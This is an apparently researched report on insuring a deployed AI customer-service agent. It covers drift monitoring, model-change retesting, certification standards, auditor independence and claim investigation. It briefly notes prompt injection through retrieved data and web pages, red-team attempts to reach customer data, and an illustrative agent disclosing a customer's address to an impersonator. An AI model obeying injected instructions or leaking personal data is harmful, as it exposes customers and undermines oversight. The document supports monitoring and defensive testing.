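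They consider a 5 per cent false-alarm rate too strict, because a false alarm leads only to a review, while a missed change leaves wrong prices in use. They suggest that 32 per cent or more may suit insurers better. That makes sense for the annual check they describe, but in a weekly check a 32 per cent rate would produce about 17 false alarms a year.

For the customer-service agent, virtual drift can be the more expensive kind. In the earlier example, where account changes rose from 5 to 20 per cent of conversations, disclosures would quadruple. Podkopaev and Ramdas draw a distinction that suits an insurer better here, calling a change harmful if it raises the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance, whatever its cause. A harmful change can look mild. In one of their experiments, shifting the position of handwritten digits looked like the mildest of several changes but reduced the model's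 accuracy in reading them the most.

Steiner and Woodall's rule can distinguish a riskier mix of cases from a worse agent, because p can differ from case to case. If p is 2 per cent for account changes and 0.32 per cent for the rest, the score would not tend to rise when only the mix changes. A score with a single p of 0.4 per cent would tend to rise and trigger an alarm after about four months. An insurer needs both scores, since the first helps to find a fault in the agent and the second shows that the premium has become too low.

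### The gaps that NIST identified

In March 2026 the US standards agency NIST published a report on monitoring AI systems after launch. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers. They record the problems that practitioners described and leave the solutions to later work. Several of these problems bear directly on insurance:

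- Practitioners lack trusted standards for what to measure, which baseline to use, and how far a system may depart from it before somebody must act.
- Correct answers to grade against often arrive late, cost too much, or don't exist.
- Gradual declines in performance are hard to detect.
- Logs sit in separate systems that are difficult to join up.
- Companies often have no plan for what to do after they find an anomaly.
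- Few companies have an incentive to report incidents or share what they learn.

An insurance contract could solve some of these problems. It can specify the baseline, the limit and the person who must respond, and it can include a premium discount that gives the company a reason to report. It can't supply correct answers or link the logs.

The tested error rate of 0.4 per cent is an estimate. After a test of 3,000 conversations, the agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7 per cent. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method raises an alarm only when the lowest plausible live rate exceeds the highest plausible tested rate plus the tolerance. Even with no tolerance, a doubling to 0.8 per cent would be very hard to detect. The cumulative rule treats 0.4 per cent as exact, so if the true rate had been 0.7 per cent from the start, it would raise an alarm after about 11 weeks even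 though the agent had not changed. That alarm would still be useful to an insurer, because the price was too low from the first day.

### What monitoring misses

Some errors are discovered long after the conversation. If the agent misinforms a customer about a warranty, the customer may not find out until the product breaks a year later. Graders who know the warranty terms can catch such an error straight away, but a monitor based on complaints can't. If complaints take an average of eight weeks to arrive, the agent makes another 600 or so extra errors before the evidence begins to accumulate.

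Sampling rarely catches rare, severe failures. Suppose the agent exposes a large batch of records once in 100,000 conversations, or about ten times a year. Grading 500 conversations a week gives a 23 per cent chance of seeing at least one such failure in a year, and the cumulative rule would take about 46 years to detect a doubling of the rate. Even if the company graded every conversation, detection would take more than a year. The company is better off checking every large data access automatically and limiting how many records the agent can open.

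The grading model can also fail. If the agent starts making a new kind of mistake that the grading model doesn't detect, the score will stay low. If the company updates the grading model, the score may rise or fall even if the agent hasn't changed. Planting known errors in each week's sample, as testers can do before launch, would reveal both problems.

The delays and false-alarm rates above also depend on the assumption that errors are independent. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues that this is often unrealistic, because users react to earlier answers, and tools and retrieved documents carry effects from one interaction to the next. One corrupted product record could cause seven wrong refunds in an afternoon. If all seven were in the sample, they would raise the score by about 4.8, which is enough to trigger an alarm without any other errors.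 Staff would want to know about the record, but the agent's general error rate might not have changed.

Some harm never enters the logs. Customers may give up on a valid refund without complaining, and employees may use AI tools through personal accounts that their employer can't see. Rao and colleagues also cite harm that is spread over thousands of people and too small to observe in any one case. An agent that slightly discourages every customer from claiming compensation could pass each individual check and still lead to a class action.

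There is limited evidence that monitoring tools work. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that presented an approach or a tool, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic journals, including claims by the companies that sell the tools.

### What an alarm should trigger under the policy

An alarm should start an investigation rather than cancel the cover, because some alarms will be false. If the agent's error rate doubled once every two years and false alarms occurred once every four years, a third of all alarms would be false. Automatic cancellation would also give the company a reason to grade leniently or sample less.

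A workable clause might require the company to tell the insurer within a few days and to limit the damage while staff look for the cause. For the customer-service agent, that could mean sending account changes to staff and lowering the refund limit. Xie lists similar responses to an alarm, including human review, an audit, a switch to a fallback system and the suspension of one feature. A milder option is to change a setting, such as the threshold at which the agent hands conversations to staff. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) describes a method that tracks many possible thresholds at once and marks those that no longer keep the risk within its limit, which could help the company choose a more cautious one.

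Once staff have fixed the fault, the company can reset the score to zero. If the higher rate is permanent, the expected loss is $400,000 a year instead of $200,000, so the policy should state whether the insurer may raise the premium before renewal.

*Why continuous monitoring will define AI insurance*, an August 2026 article by the law firm Browne Jacobson, predicts that monitoring may become a minimum requirement, as secure login already is in cyber insurance. Companies without it could face higher deductibles, face lower limits for some losses, or be refused insurance. The firm also suggests that policies could use a monitoring threshold to define when an insured event begins. That would need careful drafting, because if the event began only at the alarm, the 460 extra errors made during the six-week delay might not be covered.

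Monitoring records can also count against the policyholder. Browne Jacobson expects disputes over gaps in logs, slow responses to alerts, and problems that were visible in the data before the company bought the policy. If a company applies for renewal with a score of 4.5, it has not yet had an alarm, but its insurer could argue that it knew of a problem and should have disclosed it. The parties can avoid that argument by including the current score in the renewal application.

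## What happens to the cover when the model changes?

The cumulative monitoring rule would need about six weeks to detect a doubling of the customer-service agent's error rate. With gradual drift, an insurer may have to accept that kind of delay. But a new model goes live on a particular day, so the company can test it first and agree with the insurer in advance what happens if the results are worse. All figures for the agent are illustrative.

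### Which changes matter

During a one-year policy, the company may change the agent's foundation model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieved data or safeguards, or use it for something new. A full assessment after every change would cost too much. The table shows one way to sort the changes. A partial retest repeats the tests that the change could affect, while fresh underwriting reconsiders the whole risk and its price.

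| Change | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More conversations of the same kinds | Notice | Exposure rises, but the tested error rate still applies |
| A lower refund limit | Notice | The largest possible refund loss falls |
| An edited prompt | Partial retest | One instruction can affect unrelated tasks |
| A new source of retrieved data | Partial retest | The agent may misread it, or an attacker may hide instructions in it |
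| A different reply filter | Partial retest | The tested error rate included the old filter's effect |
| A new foundation model | Partial retest, using all 3,000 tasks and the red-team attacks | Errors can appear anywhere, but the tools, limits and customers stay the same |
| A new tool or permission, such as changing bank details | Fresh underwriting | The worst possible loss is different |
| A new use, such as financial advice | Fresh underwriting | The old tests contain no such conversations |

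The effects of prompt edits are easy to underestimate. In 2026, a prompt instruction to write less was one of the changes that made Claude Code worse, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for regulators. A large shift in a model's abilities or refusals would trigger a full re-evaluation. A smaller shift in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. If the provider changed a component, such as a prompt, filter or tool, it would have to disclose the change within a set period. An insurer should be stricter about component changes, because a new tool that can change bank details could cause a very large loss on its first day.

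### Pinning a version

A company can prevent some changes by pinning a version, which means requesting one fixed release of a model instead of a general name that points to whichever release is current. DeepSeek, for example, kept the general name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine model providers. All nine offered versioned names, but only five documented how to pin a fixed release, and only two published which release each general name pointed to. Eight kept a public change log, but only two explicitly flagged the changes that affected safety. None gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. Such a check is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate already identifies each version by a hash of its contents.

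Pinning a model version only postpones a change, because providers retire old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. A company could choose a version and a host that will keep it available until the policy ends. But moving to another host is also a change. For example, Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not.

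A pinned model can also get worse without a new release. During the problems of August 2025, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic between servers. In the worst hour, 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different purpose. On Bedrock, the peak was 0.18 per cent. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the model weights were unaffected during the Claude Code problems of 2026, so checking the model's version would not have detected them.

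### Detecting an unannounced change

A customer can detect many hidden changes from a model's answers alone. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes the cheapest method. When its randomness is set to the minimum, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token, and the model's choice varies between them. Even a tiny change to the model can break the tie.

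The method has three steps:

1. Send many very short prompts three times each, and keep those that produce different answers.
2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record the usual mix of answers.
3. At each later check, send the five prompts three times each and compare the answers with that record.

The check needs several prompts because a tie can appear broken by chance. If two tokens are equally likely, three answers in a row to one prompt will match a quarter of the time, but this will happen on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

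Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints (interfaces through which a company serves a model) for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. In one case, the host confirmed in its public log that it had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model. At this rate, if every endpoint were equally likely to change, more than 90 per cent would change at least once during a one-year policy. The sample leaned towards cheap models, so the rate may be lower for the leading developers' own services.

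Checking one of these endpoints every hour would cost about 52 cents a year. In controlled experiments on small open models, the method cost $2.20 a year and was slightly more accurate than the approach from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares larger samples of answers and cost $67 a year. But Chauvin and colleagues found suitable prompts on only 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched, and the method fails if the provider hides the start of the model's reasoning.

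A dishonest provider could also recognise such odd prompts and send them to the original model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) avoids this by using prompts that look like ordinary traffic. But the tester needs full access to a reference copy of the model, which rules out most closed models.

These methods can detect that a model has changed, but not whether it has become more dangerous. An alarm should therefore lead to a retest rather than a new price. The retest may need the provider's permission. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers have terms that either restrict benchmarking or forbid competitive uses in language that might cover benchmarking. They propose legal protection for testing in the public interest, but suggest that testers might have to show non-commercial intent, which would be hard for an insurer.

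### Paired retesting

Suppose the company wants to move the agent to a newer model halfway through the policy year. It runs both models on the same 3,000 tasks, with the same settings and grader. The old model fails 12 tasks and the new one fails 22.

| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 2,974 | 14 |
| Old model fails | 4 | 8 |

An insurer that treated these as two separate samples would get a p-value of about 0.12. This means two equally good models would differ by at least this much about 12 per cent of the time, so the result would be inconclusive.

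That calculation ignores the fact that both models faced the same tasks. The tasks that both passed or both failed say nothing about which model is better, which leaves the 18 on which they differed. If the models were equally good, each of those 18 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4, in either direction, is

p = 2 × (1 + 18 + 153 + 816 + 3,060) / 2¹⁸ ≈ 0.03

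The terms in brackets count the ways in which 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 of the 18 tasks could favour the new model. The paired comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the new model is worse, but the size of the difference is still uncertain. The new error rate is 1.8 times the old one, with a 95 per cent interval from about 1.1 to 3.1.

The insurer also needs to know what kinds of error the new model makes. In the premium example, a wrong refund costs the insurer about $2.70 on average and a disclosure of customer data about $190, including the many errors that never become claims. Ten extra failures in 3,000 tasks correspond to about 3,300 extra errors a year, which would add about $9,000 to the expected loss if all were wrong refunds and $640,000 if all were disclosures.

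In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) use the term "negative flip" for a newer model doing worse on a specific task, which can happen even if the model is better overall. They therefore recommend grouping tests by type of risk, setting a minimum result for each group, and blocking any update that falls below one of these minimums. For a coding assistant, they suggest requiring that more than 95 per cent of database tasks pass and that the security tests find no violations.

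In a test of seven Claude models on 25 coding prompts, database and login code stayed fairly stable from model to model, but tasks that required a strict output format often failed. One model wrote in the wrong programming language, and another wrapped its answers in extra data. A company that looked only at the average could have missed these failures.

They also saw one model pass every test of a database function and fail one the next day, which they took as a sign of a hidden change by the provider. With only three to five runs of each prompt, random variation is at least as likely an explanation. The coin-toss calculation allows for this, because random failures are as likely to count against the old model as the new one. To use it, the company must have kept the old model's results or still be able to run that model. This is another reason to pin a version and test before the provider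 retires the old one.

### How much old evidence should count

After six months and two claims, the insurer's estimate for the agent was a gamma distribution with a shape of 6 and a rate of 0.9, or about 6.7 claims a year. That evidence is about the old model. It is still useful because the customers, tools and refund rules are the same, but giving it full weight would make the insurer too confident about a model it has never seen in use.

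The insurer can reduce the weight of the old evidence by multiplying the shape and the rate by the same fraction, which leaves the mean unchanged. The variance is the shape divided by the square of the rate, so halving both doubles the variance.

| Weight on old evidence | Shape | Rate | Mean claims a year | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 80% | 4.8 | 0.72 | 6.7 | 9.3 |
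| 50% | 3 | 0.45 | 6.7 | 14.8 |

If the insurer charges for the 75th percentile of the claim rate, halving the weight of the old evidence raises the charge for uncertainty from about $32,000 to $41,000 a year. It also makes the estimate respond faster to new claims. If four claims arrived in the three months after the change, the estimate would rise to 10 a year, compared with 8.7 at full weight.

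New tests can then narrow the estimate. If a large retest found that the two models failed at almost the same rate, the insurer might restore the weight to 80 per cent. After the retest with 12 and 22 failures, it should also multiply the mean by 22/12, raising it from 6.7 to about 12.2 claims a year.

The weight of one half is a judgement. A small prompt edit might justify 90 per cent, and a switch to another developer's model perhaps 25 per cent. An insurer that had watched many customers change models could check how far their claim rates moved and set the weight from that. It could also discount some of the old data less than the rest, because after a model change, past data on the cost of a privacy claim is still much more reliable than past data on the error rate.

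### Changing the terms during the policy

Munich Re lists three ways to modify a policy when the foundation model behind an insured product changes:

- Pause the guarantee or policy if it expects or detects a significant decline in the foundation model.
- Move the guaranteed threshold so that the insurer's risk stays constant.
- Change the fee to match the new risk.

All three protect the insurer but leave the buyer with different problems. A pause is worst for the buyer because it removes cover just when errors have become more likely. Pausing on an *expected* decline is especially hard on buyers, since they could lose cover before anything has gone wrong.

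Raising the threshold keeps the policy in force but can remove most of its value. Suppose a vendor promises that the agent's error rate will not exceed 0.5 per cent, and owes its customer $50 for each error above that. At the new model's rate of 0.73 per cent, the vendor would owe about $117,000 a year. If the insurer raised its own threshold to 0.9 per cent, it would expect to pay almost nothing, but the vendor would still owe the $117,000 because its promise to the customer has not changed.

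A higher fee keeps the cover in place but makes its cost harder to predict. If the liability insurer raised its estimate from 6.7 to 12.2 claims with six months left, the extra premium would be about $85,000. Given the uncertainty in the retest, the right figure could be from $10,000 to $211,000. A company facing that bill might delay an upgrade that also fixed security problems, or not tell the insurer about the change.

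A fairer contract would set terms according to who controls the change. If the company has pinned its model and chooses to upgrade, it can wait for the retest and the new price, and keep the old model if it dislikes either. If the provider changes the model without warning, the existing terms should continue for a fixed period after the company finds out, so that it has time to test, switch or restrict the agent. A cap on fee increases would let the company budget for the worst case, and the fee should fall if the new model proves safer.

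These terms would be little help if the policy excluded the loss. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at upstream model providers for now, because one failure could affect many customers. Depending on the exclusion's wording, a company harmed by its provider's faulty update might have no cover.

### What regulators do about planned changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get changes approved in advance. Under *§ 360e–4* of the U.S. Code, a change needs no new application if it is consistent with an approved "predetermined change control plan". The device must also be safe and effective without the change, so a manufacturer cannot launch a weak product by promising to fix it later.

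FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts for such a plan, and the FDA's August 2025 version has the same structure:

- A description of each planned change.
- A protocol for making and testing the changes, with pass marks set in advance.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer records the result and does not release the change. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new application.

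The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. This guards against a slow decline. If the customer-service agent's error rate rose by a tenth with each update, every version might look acceptable compared with the previous one, but after seven updates the rate would have almost doubled.

The EU AI Act relies more on a general definition, which applies to high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. A change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after launch, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment and documentation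 do not count. A company that substantially modifies another firm's high-risk system can take on the provider's legal duties, so a liability insurer would want to know about such modifications.

Both regimes reward planning, but the FDA's gives a company more certainty because the regulator approves specific changes and tests beforehand. Abraham and Bucknall criticise terms such as "substantial modification" for lacking clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models include an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A retailer can also change an agent's behaviour without any training, by editing its prompt.

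Neither regime would normally apply to a retailer's refund agent, but its insurer could borrow the FDA's approach. The FDA wants a description of specific changes, which suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model. A retailer that rents a model can't describe the provider's next release, so its plan would have to specify the tests instead. The plan might allow any newer release from the same provider if it failed fewer than eight more of the 3,000 tasks than either the original model or the previous one, and the red team found no new way to reach customer data.

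Under that rule, the company would reject the new model in the example, which failed ten more tasks than the old one. If two equally good models differed on 18 tasks, the rule would wrongly reject the new one about 5 per cent of the time. But more often than not, it would accept a model whose error rate had risen by half. The comparison with the original model limits that weakness, because several small increases would eventually add up to a failed test.

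## Who does the testing, and what keeps the requirements current?

A plan for approving model updates works only if someone has kept the old model's results, can rerun the same 3,000 tasks, and has the power to stop a launch. The retailer that runs the customer-service agent in the invented example could do all of this itself, but its insurer would then depend on the retailer's own evidence to price the retailer's risk. All figures for the agent are illustrative.

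### Who does what

The table shows one way to divide the work. It draws on Trout and colleagues and on AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system.

| Party | What it records | Skills it needs | How often it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Versions, permissions, conversations, tool calls, near misses | Running the agent, grading errors, stopping it safely | Daily, with a graded sample each week |
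| Model provider | Releases, changes to filters and servers, incidents, retirement dates | Model evaluation, software engineering | At every release or incident |
| Outside tester | The exact system tested, the method, all results and their limits | Statistics, red teaming, knowledge of the customer's trade | Every three months and after major changes |
| Standards body | Requirements, reasons for each revision, approved auditors | Security, testing, law | Every few months for AI agents |
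| Underwriter | Evidence used, assumptions, price, conditions | Pricing, interpreting test results | At application, renewal and major changes |
| Claims staff | Cause, cost, the control that failed, time to detection | Policy wording, valuing losses, reading traces | Within hours of a serious incident, then on each claim |

The tester should report results and leave the decisions to others. For the customer-service agent, the tester reports a 0.4 per cent error rate, the retailer decides whether that is good enough to launch, and the underwriter decides whether to insure the agent and at what price. AIUC likewise says that banks should judge for themselves whether a system is too risky.

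Large companies can also gain some independence by dividing the work among internal teams. AIUC recommends that the team running a system document its risks and controls, that a separate team challenge the test plan and pass marks, and that internal audit check whether the controls work. Companies bring in outside experts when they lack the skills, independence or access to do this properly. A small retailer has no separate teams, so it needs an outside tester more.

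The scarcest skill may be stopping an incident in progress. Cyber insurers already run 24-hour hotlines and keep lists of approved lawyers and forensic firms. Trout and colleagues want similar lists of specialists who can isolate a faulty agent or return it to an earlier version, but few such specialists exist yet. Speed matters because an agent repeats its mistakes. If a fault made the customer-service agent disclose data in every conversation about account changes, it would expose about 137 customers a day.

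Underwriters also need enough technical knowledge to question what applicants tell them. In one survey that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups and asked different questions, but the gap suggests that many underwriters are too trusting.

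### Four standards, and how they treat hallucination

A shared standard saves each insurer from writing its own requirements. Trout and colleagues compare four:

- **ISO 42001** covers how an organisation manages AI. It comes from the International Organization for Standardization, which has no connection with the Insurance Services Office that drafted the AI exclusions.
- **The AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary guidance from NIST, with a supplement on generative AI.
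- **STAR for AI** is a certification scheme from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body.
- **AIUC-1** is AIUC's certification standard for AI agents.

| | ISO 42001 | NIST framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | Little | Moderate | High | High |
| Reliability tests | Required, no pass mark | Recommended, no pass mark | Required, no pass mark | Required every quarter, reportedly with pass marks |
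| Certification | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Revision cycle | Probably five years | Several years | Unknown | Quarterly |
| Hallucination | Not named | Named, with suggested safeguards | Covered by a general control on invalid outputs | Named, with specific safeguards and outside tests |

Suppose the customer-service agent invents a 90-day returns period. ISO 42001 requires the retailer to define and document how it verifies the agent, but the retailer could choose checks that don't cover returns. The NIST supplement recommends ways to measure and reduce invented answers, which it calls confabulation, but nobody certifies that the retailer followed them. STAR for AI requires the retailer to validate the agent's outputs but doesn't specify how to prevent invented answers. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards, such as a filter that checks whether the company's documents support an answer, and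 citations that let customers check the answer themselves.

Trout works for AIUC and so has a conflict of interest in this comparison. The paper's disclosure lists three AIUC employees among its authors, but the title page lists four. Trout and colleagues tried to limit the conflict by judging every standard on the same points and asking the other co-authors to review the section for accuracy. Those co-authors take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better than the other standards.

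Most of the comparison seems fair. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, an independent assessment by the cybersecurity executive Zeltser, also describes ISO 42001 as a certifiable standard for management systems and the NIST framework as guidance with no direct route to certification. Trout and colleagues write that ISO 42001's control on verification offers no further guidance, which is probably too harsh because the standard has an annex on how to implement its controls.

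Their claim about AIUC-1's pass marks is harder to confirm. A copy of the hallucination-testing control in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* requires outside experts to test at least every three months, report their findings and track improvements, but it gives no pass mark. AIUC may set one elsewhere. An underwriter should ask for both the pass mark and the agent's score. If the standard allowed failures in up to 1 per cent of conversations, an agent that failed in 0.9 per cent would earn the same certificate as one that failed in 0.4 per cent, despite failing more than twice as often.

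Quarterly revision suits a technology that changes this fast. The closest precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which property insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electricity. In 1996 it published a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code required them in 1999. A three-year gap was reasonable for household wiring, but the customer-service agent might run on several different models in that time.

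Frequent revision also makes claims data harder for insurers to use. A certificate from January and one from October may reflect different requirements, so an insurer has to record the version of the standard alongside each claim. With only a few dozen customers certified under each version, insurers will need a long time to learn which revisions reduced losses. A standards body could help by keeping a core set of tests unchanged when it adds new ones.

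### What makes an outside assessment credible

Access determines what an assessor can check. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels for AI developers. They recommend the lowest as a baseline for all frontier AI developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. At the second level, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. An insurer could apply the same idea to a retailer, for example by asking for a direct check of the agent's live settings instead of relying on the retailer's description of them.

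To protect trade secrets, a company can let a few auditors read sensitive material on its premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own performance measures. Companies should be able to correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions.

Independence is difficult when the company under review chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

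- Auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they assess.
- Standard contract terms make it harder to shop around for a favourable auditor.
- People wait for a period before moving between audit roles and the industry, in either direction.
- A supervisory body, similar to the one that oversees auditors of American public companies, can withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, an insurer could choose the tester and include the cost in the premium. Insurers want accurate results because they pay for errors, but a hard-pressed insurer might also favour a lenient tester to win business. Many of the people behind these proposals work for organisations that test or audit AI, and two work for AIUC, so they have an interest in demand for audits. Their safeguards would still make it harder for auditors to sell lenient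 audits.

AIUC-1 shows why such safeguards matter. Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Separate firms, including the certification company BSI, audit the paperwork and procedures, but the customer chooses the auditor and AIUC accredits it. By contrast, ISO 42001 certifiers answer to outside accreditation bodies such as ANAB in the US, which granted its first accreditation for this standard in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. AIUC-1 customers also decide what counts as an "AI agent" and which one to certify, so a retailer could certify a harmless order-tracking bot and leave out the agent that pays refunds.

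Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings, where companies pay the agencies that rate them, a practice that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if they certified unsafe agents. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that the certification comes with underwriting from Lloyd's, so other insurers probably carry at least part of the risk. For example, a certifier that earned $50,000 from a customer and bore 10 per cent of the claims would still expect to make $30,000 after passing an agent with $200,000 of expected claims. If it bore half the claims, it would expect to lose $50,000.

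Support from other organisations only partly settles the matter. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance began letting companies show AIUC-1 certification in its public registry, but the Alliance is also one of AIUC-1's technical contributors (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). The American accountants' body AICPA partnered with AIUC in October (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used audit of companies' security controls, so it could bring experience in supervising auditors. It is also revising SOC 2 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*).

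An underwriter can still use an AIUC-1 report after checking which agent, tools, model version and data the audit covered. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Brundage and colleagues would go further by requiring auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and by having the finding expire automatically when those conditions change. Under that rule, the finding that the customer-service agent fails in 0.4 per cent of conversations would lapse on the day the retailer switched models.

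### What the company has to record

After a loss, an investigator has to find out what the agent did and why. That requires records the retailer made before anyone knew there would be a claim.

| Record | Contents | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | Model, prompt, filter, tools and permissions, with dates | Which system was live at the time |
| Inputs and outputs | Customer messages, retrieved documents and replies | What information the agent had and what it told the customer |
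| Action trace | Each tool call and its result, the account used, and any human approval | What the agent did and who allowed it |
| Archived tests | Test conversations, grading rules, results and grader version | Whether the tests covered the situation |
| Run settings | Randomness settings, software versions and saved tool responses | Whether the failure happens again under the same conditions |

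Investigators need the saved tool responses because the order database will have changed by the time of the claim. They also need copies of any outside content the agent read. Trout and colleagues give the example of malicious instructions on someone else's web page, which may be gone before anyone investigates.

Because a model's replies vary, the investigator should repeat the conversation many times and report how often it goes wrong. If the provider has retired the model, the investigator can no longer do this and has only the original records. This is a good reason to investigate serious complaints promptly instead of waiting for a lawsuit.

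Experts disagree about whether to keep a model's written reasoning. Trout and colleagues would ideally include it when reconstructing an incident. AIUC advises regulators not to rely on it, because it may not match the steps the model actually took and keeping it can create privacy and legal risks. Anthropic's investigation of its cybersecurity incidents supports that caution, since the company changed its diagnosis after looking beyond the models' written reasoning. A sensible compromise is to use the reasoning to find leads and check each one against the agent's actions.

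At 50 kilobytes per conversation, a year of the agent's traces would take up 50 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Privacy is the bigger problem. The longer the retailer keeps the logs, the more people a theft would expose, but if it deletes them after three months, it may have no evidence when a claim arrives a year later. The policy should specify how long the retailer keeps full logs and who may read them.

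AIUC gives an example very close to the invented one, in which an agent might pay an unauthorised refund. The company whose agent is being tested keeps evidence of which payment tools the agent may use, its transaction limits and every tool call. An outside tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, because a configuration file can show that a limit exists but not whether it works. The final report gives the pass mark, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk.

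### From one claim to a revised test

Suppose a customer's former partner contacts the agent in March, gives the customer's order number and receives the customer's new address. The following January, the customer's lawyer claims $32,000 from the retailer. The insurer's investigation might go like this:

1. **Reading the trace.** The agent looked up the order without checking whether it belonged to the logged-in account, and the order tool returned the full record.
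2. **Checking the version history.** Nine days before the conversation, the retailer had shortened the prompt and deleted an instruction to confirm the customer's identity.
3. **Rerunning the conversation.** Investigators run it 200 times with each prompt. The agent discloses the address in 18 runs with the short prompt and in none with the old one.
4. **Deciding on cover.** The policy excludes failures of the foundation model. The same model kept the address private with the old prompt, so the retailer's edit is the more likely cause and the exclusion does not apply.
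5. **Repairing the system.** The retailer restores the instruction and changes the tool's code so that it returns only orders from the logged-in account.

The change to the tool matters more than restoring the instruction because the code prevents this kind of lookup however the agent behaves. Testing gives weaker assurance, since a true disclosure rate of 1.5 per cent could still produce zero disclosures in 200 runs.

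For claims over invented answers, Trout and colleagues suggest also running the prompt on the foundation model without the customer's software. They argue that an exclusion for upstream failures is almost unenforceable unless the policy requires the logs needed for this comparison. Few claims will be large enough to justify the comparison, but the logs have to exist in case one is.

They also want incident reports to cover the system's design, the circumstances and the agent's own error. Here, the tool returned too much information, someone gave another person's order number, and the agent treated that number as proof of identity. A report that recorded only "data leak" would give the next underwriter no reason to ask about the tool.

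The original 3,000 test conversations included nobody who used another person's order number, so the tester writes 100 new ones. With the short prompt, the agent fails nine of them. The tester chose these conversations because they were dangerous, so adding them to the old test would overstate the error rate, giving 21 errors in 3,100 conversations, or 0.68 per cent, and raising the premium by about 70 per cent. If such requests make up 1 in 2,000 real conversations, the agent receives 500 a year and discloses data in about 45 of them. That raises the overall error rate from 0.4 to about 0.404 per cent and the expected loss by about $8,600, or 4 per cent.

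The tester should therefore keep the original 3,000 conversations unchanged and report the new group's results separately. The insurer can then compare future models with past ones and check that the fault has not returned. If other retailers have had the same problem, the standards body should require order tools to check account ownership in code.

This process took ten months to start because the customer did not sue until January. Trout and colleagues warn that claims often take a year or more to influence underwriting, and that many of the lessons are out of date by then. A complaint in March, or a reviewer who stopped a similar disclosure, could have led to the same test almost immediately. Insurers should ask for reports of complaints and near misses during the policy year.

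### Why incidents stay private

A single insurer will see few claims of any one kind. With 20 independent claims, it can estimate how often they occur to within about 44 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Five similar insurers that pooled their claims, for a total of 100, could narrow the margin to about 20 per cent.

Trout and colleagues propose a shared database that records the type of system, the harm, the cost, the causes and any technical evidence. AIUC would add how the company detected the problem, how long detection took, and which safeguard limited the loss. The database needs common definitions, because one insurer may otherwise count seven refunds from a single corrupted record as one incident and another as seven.

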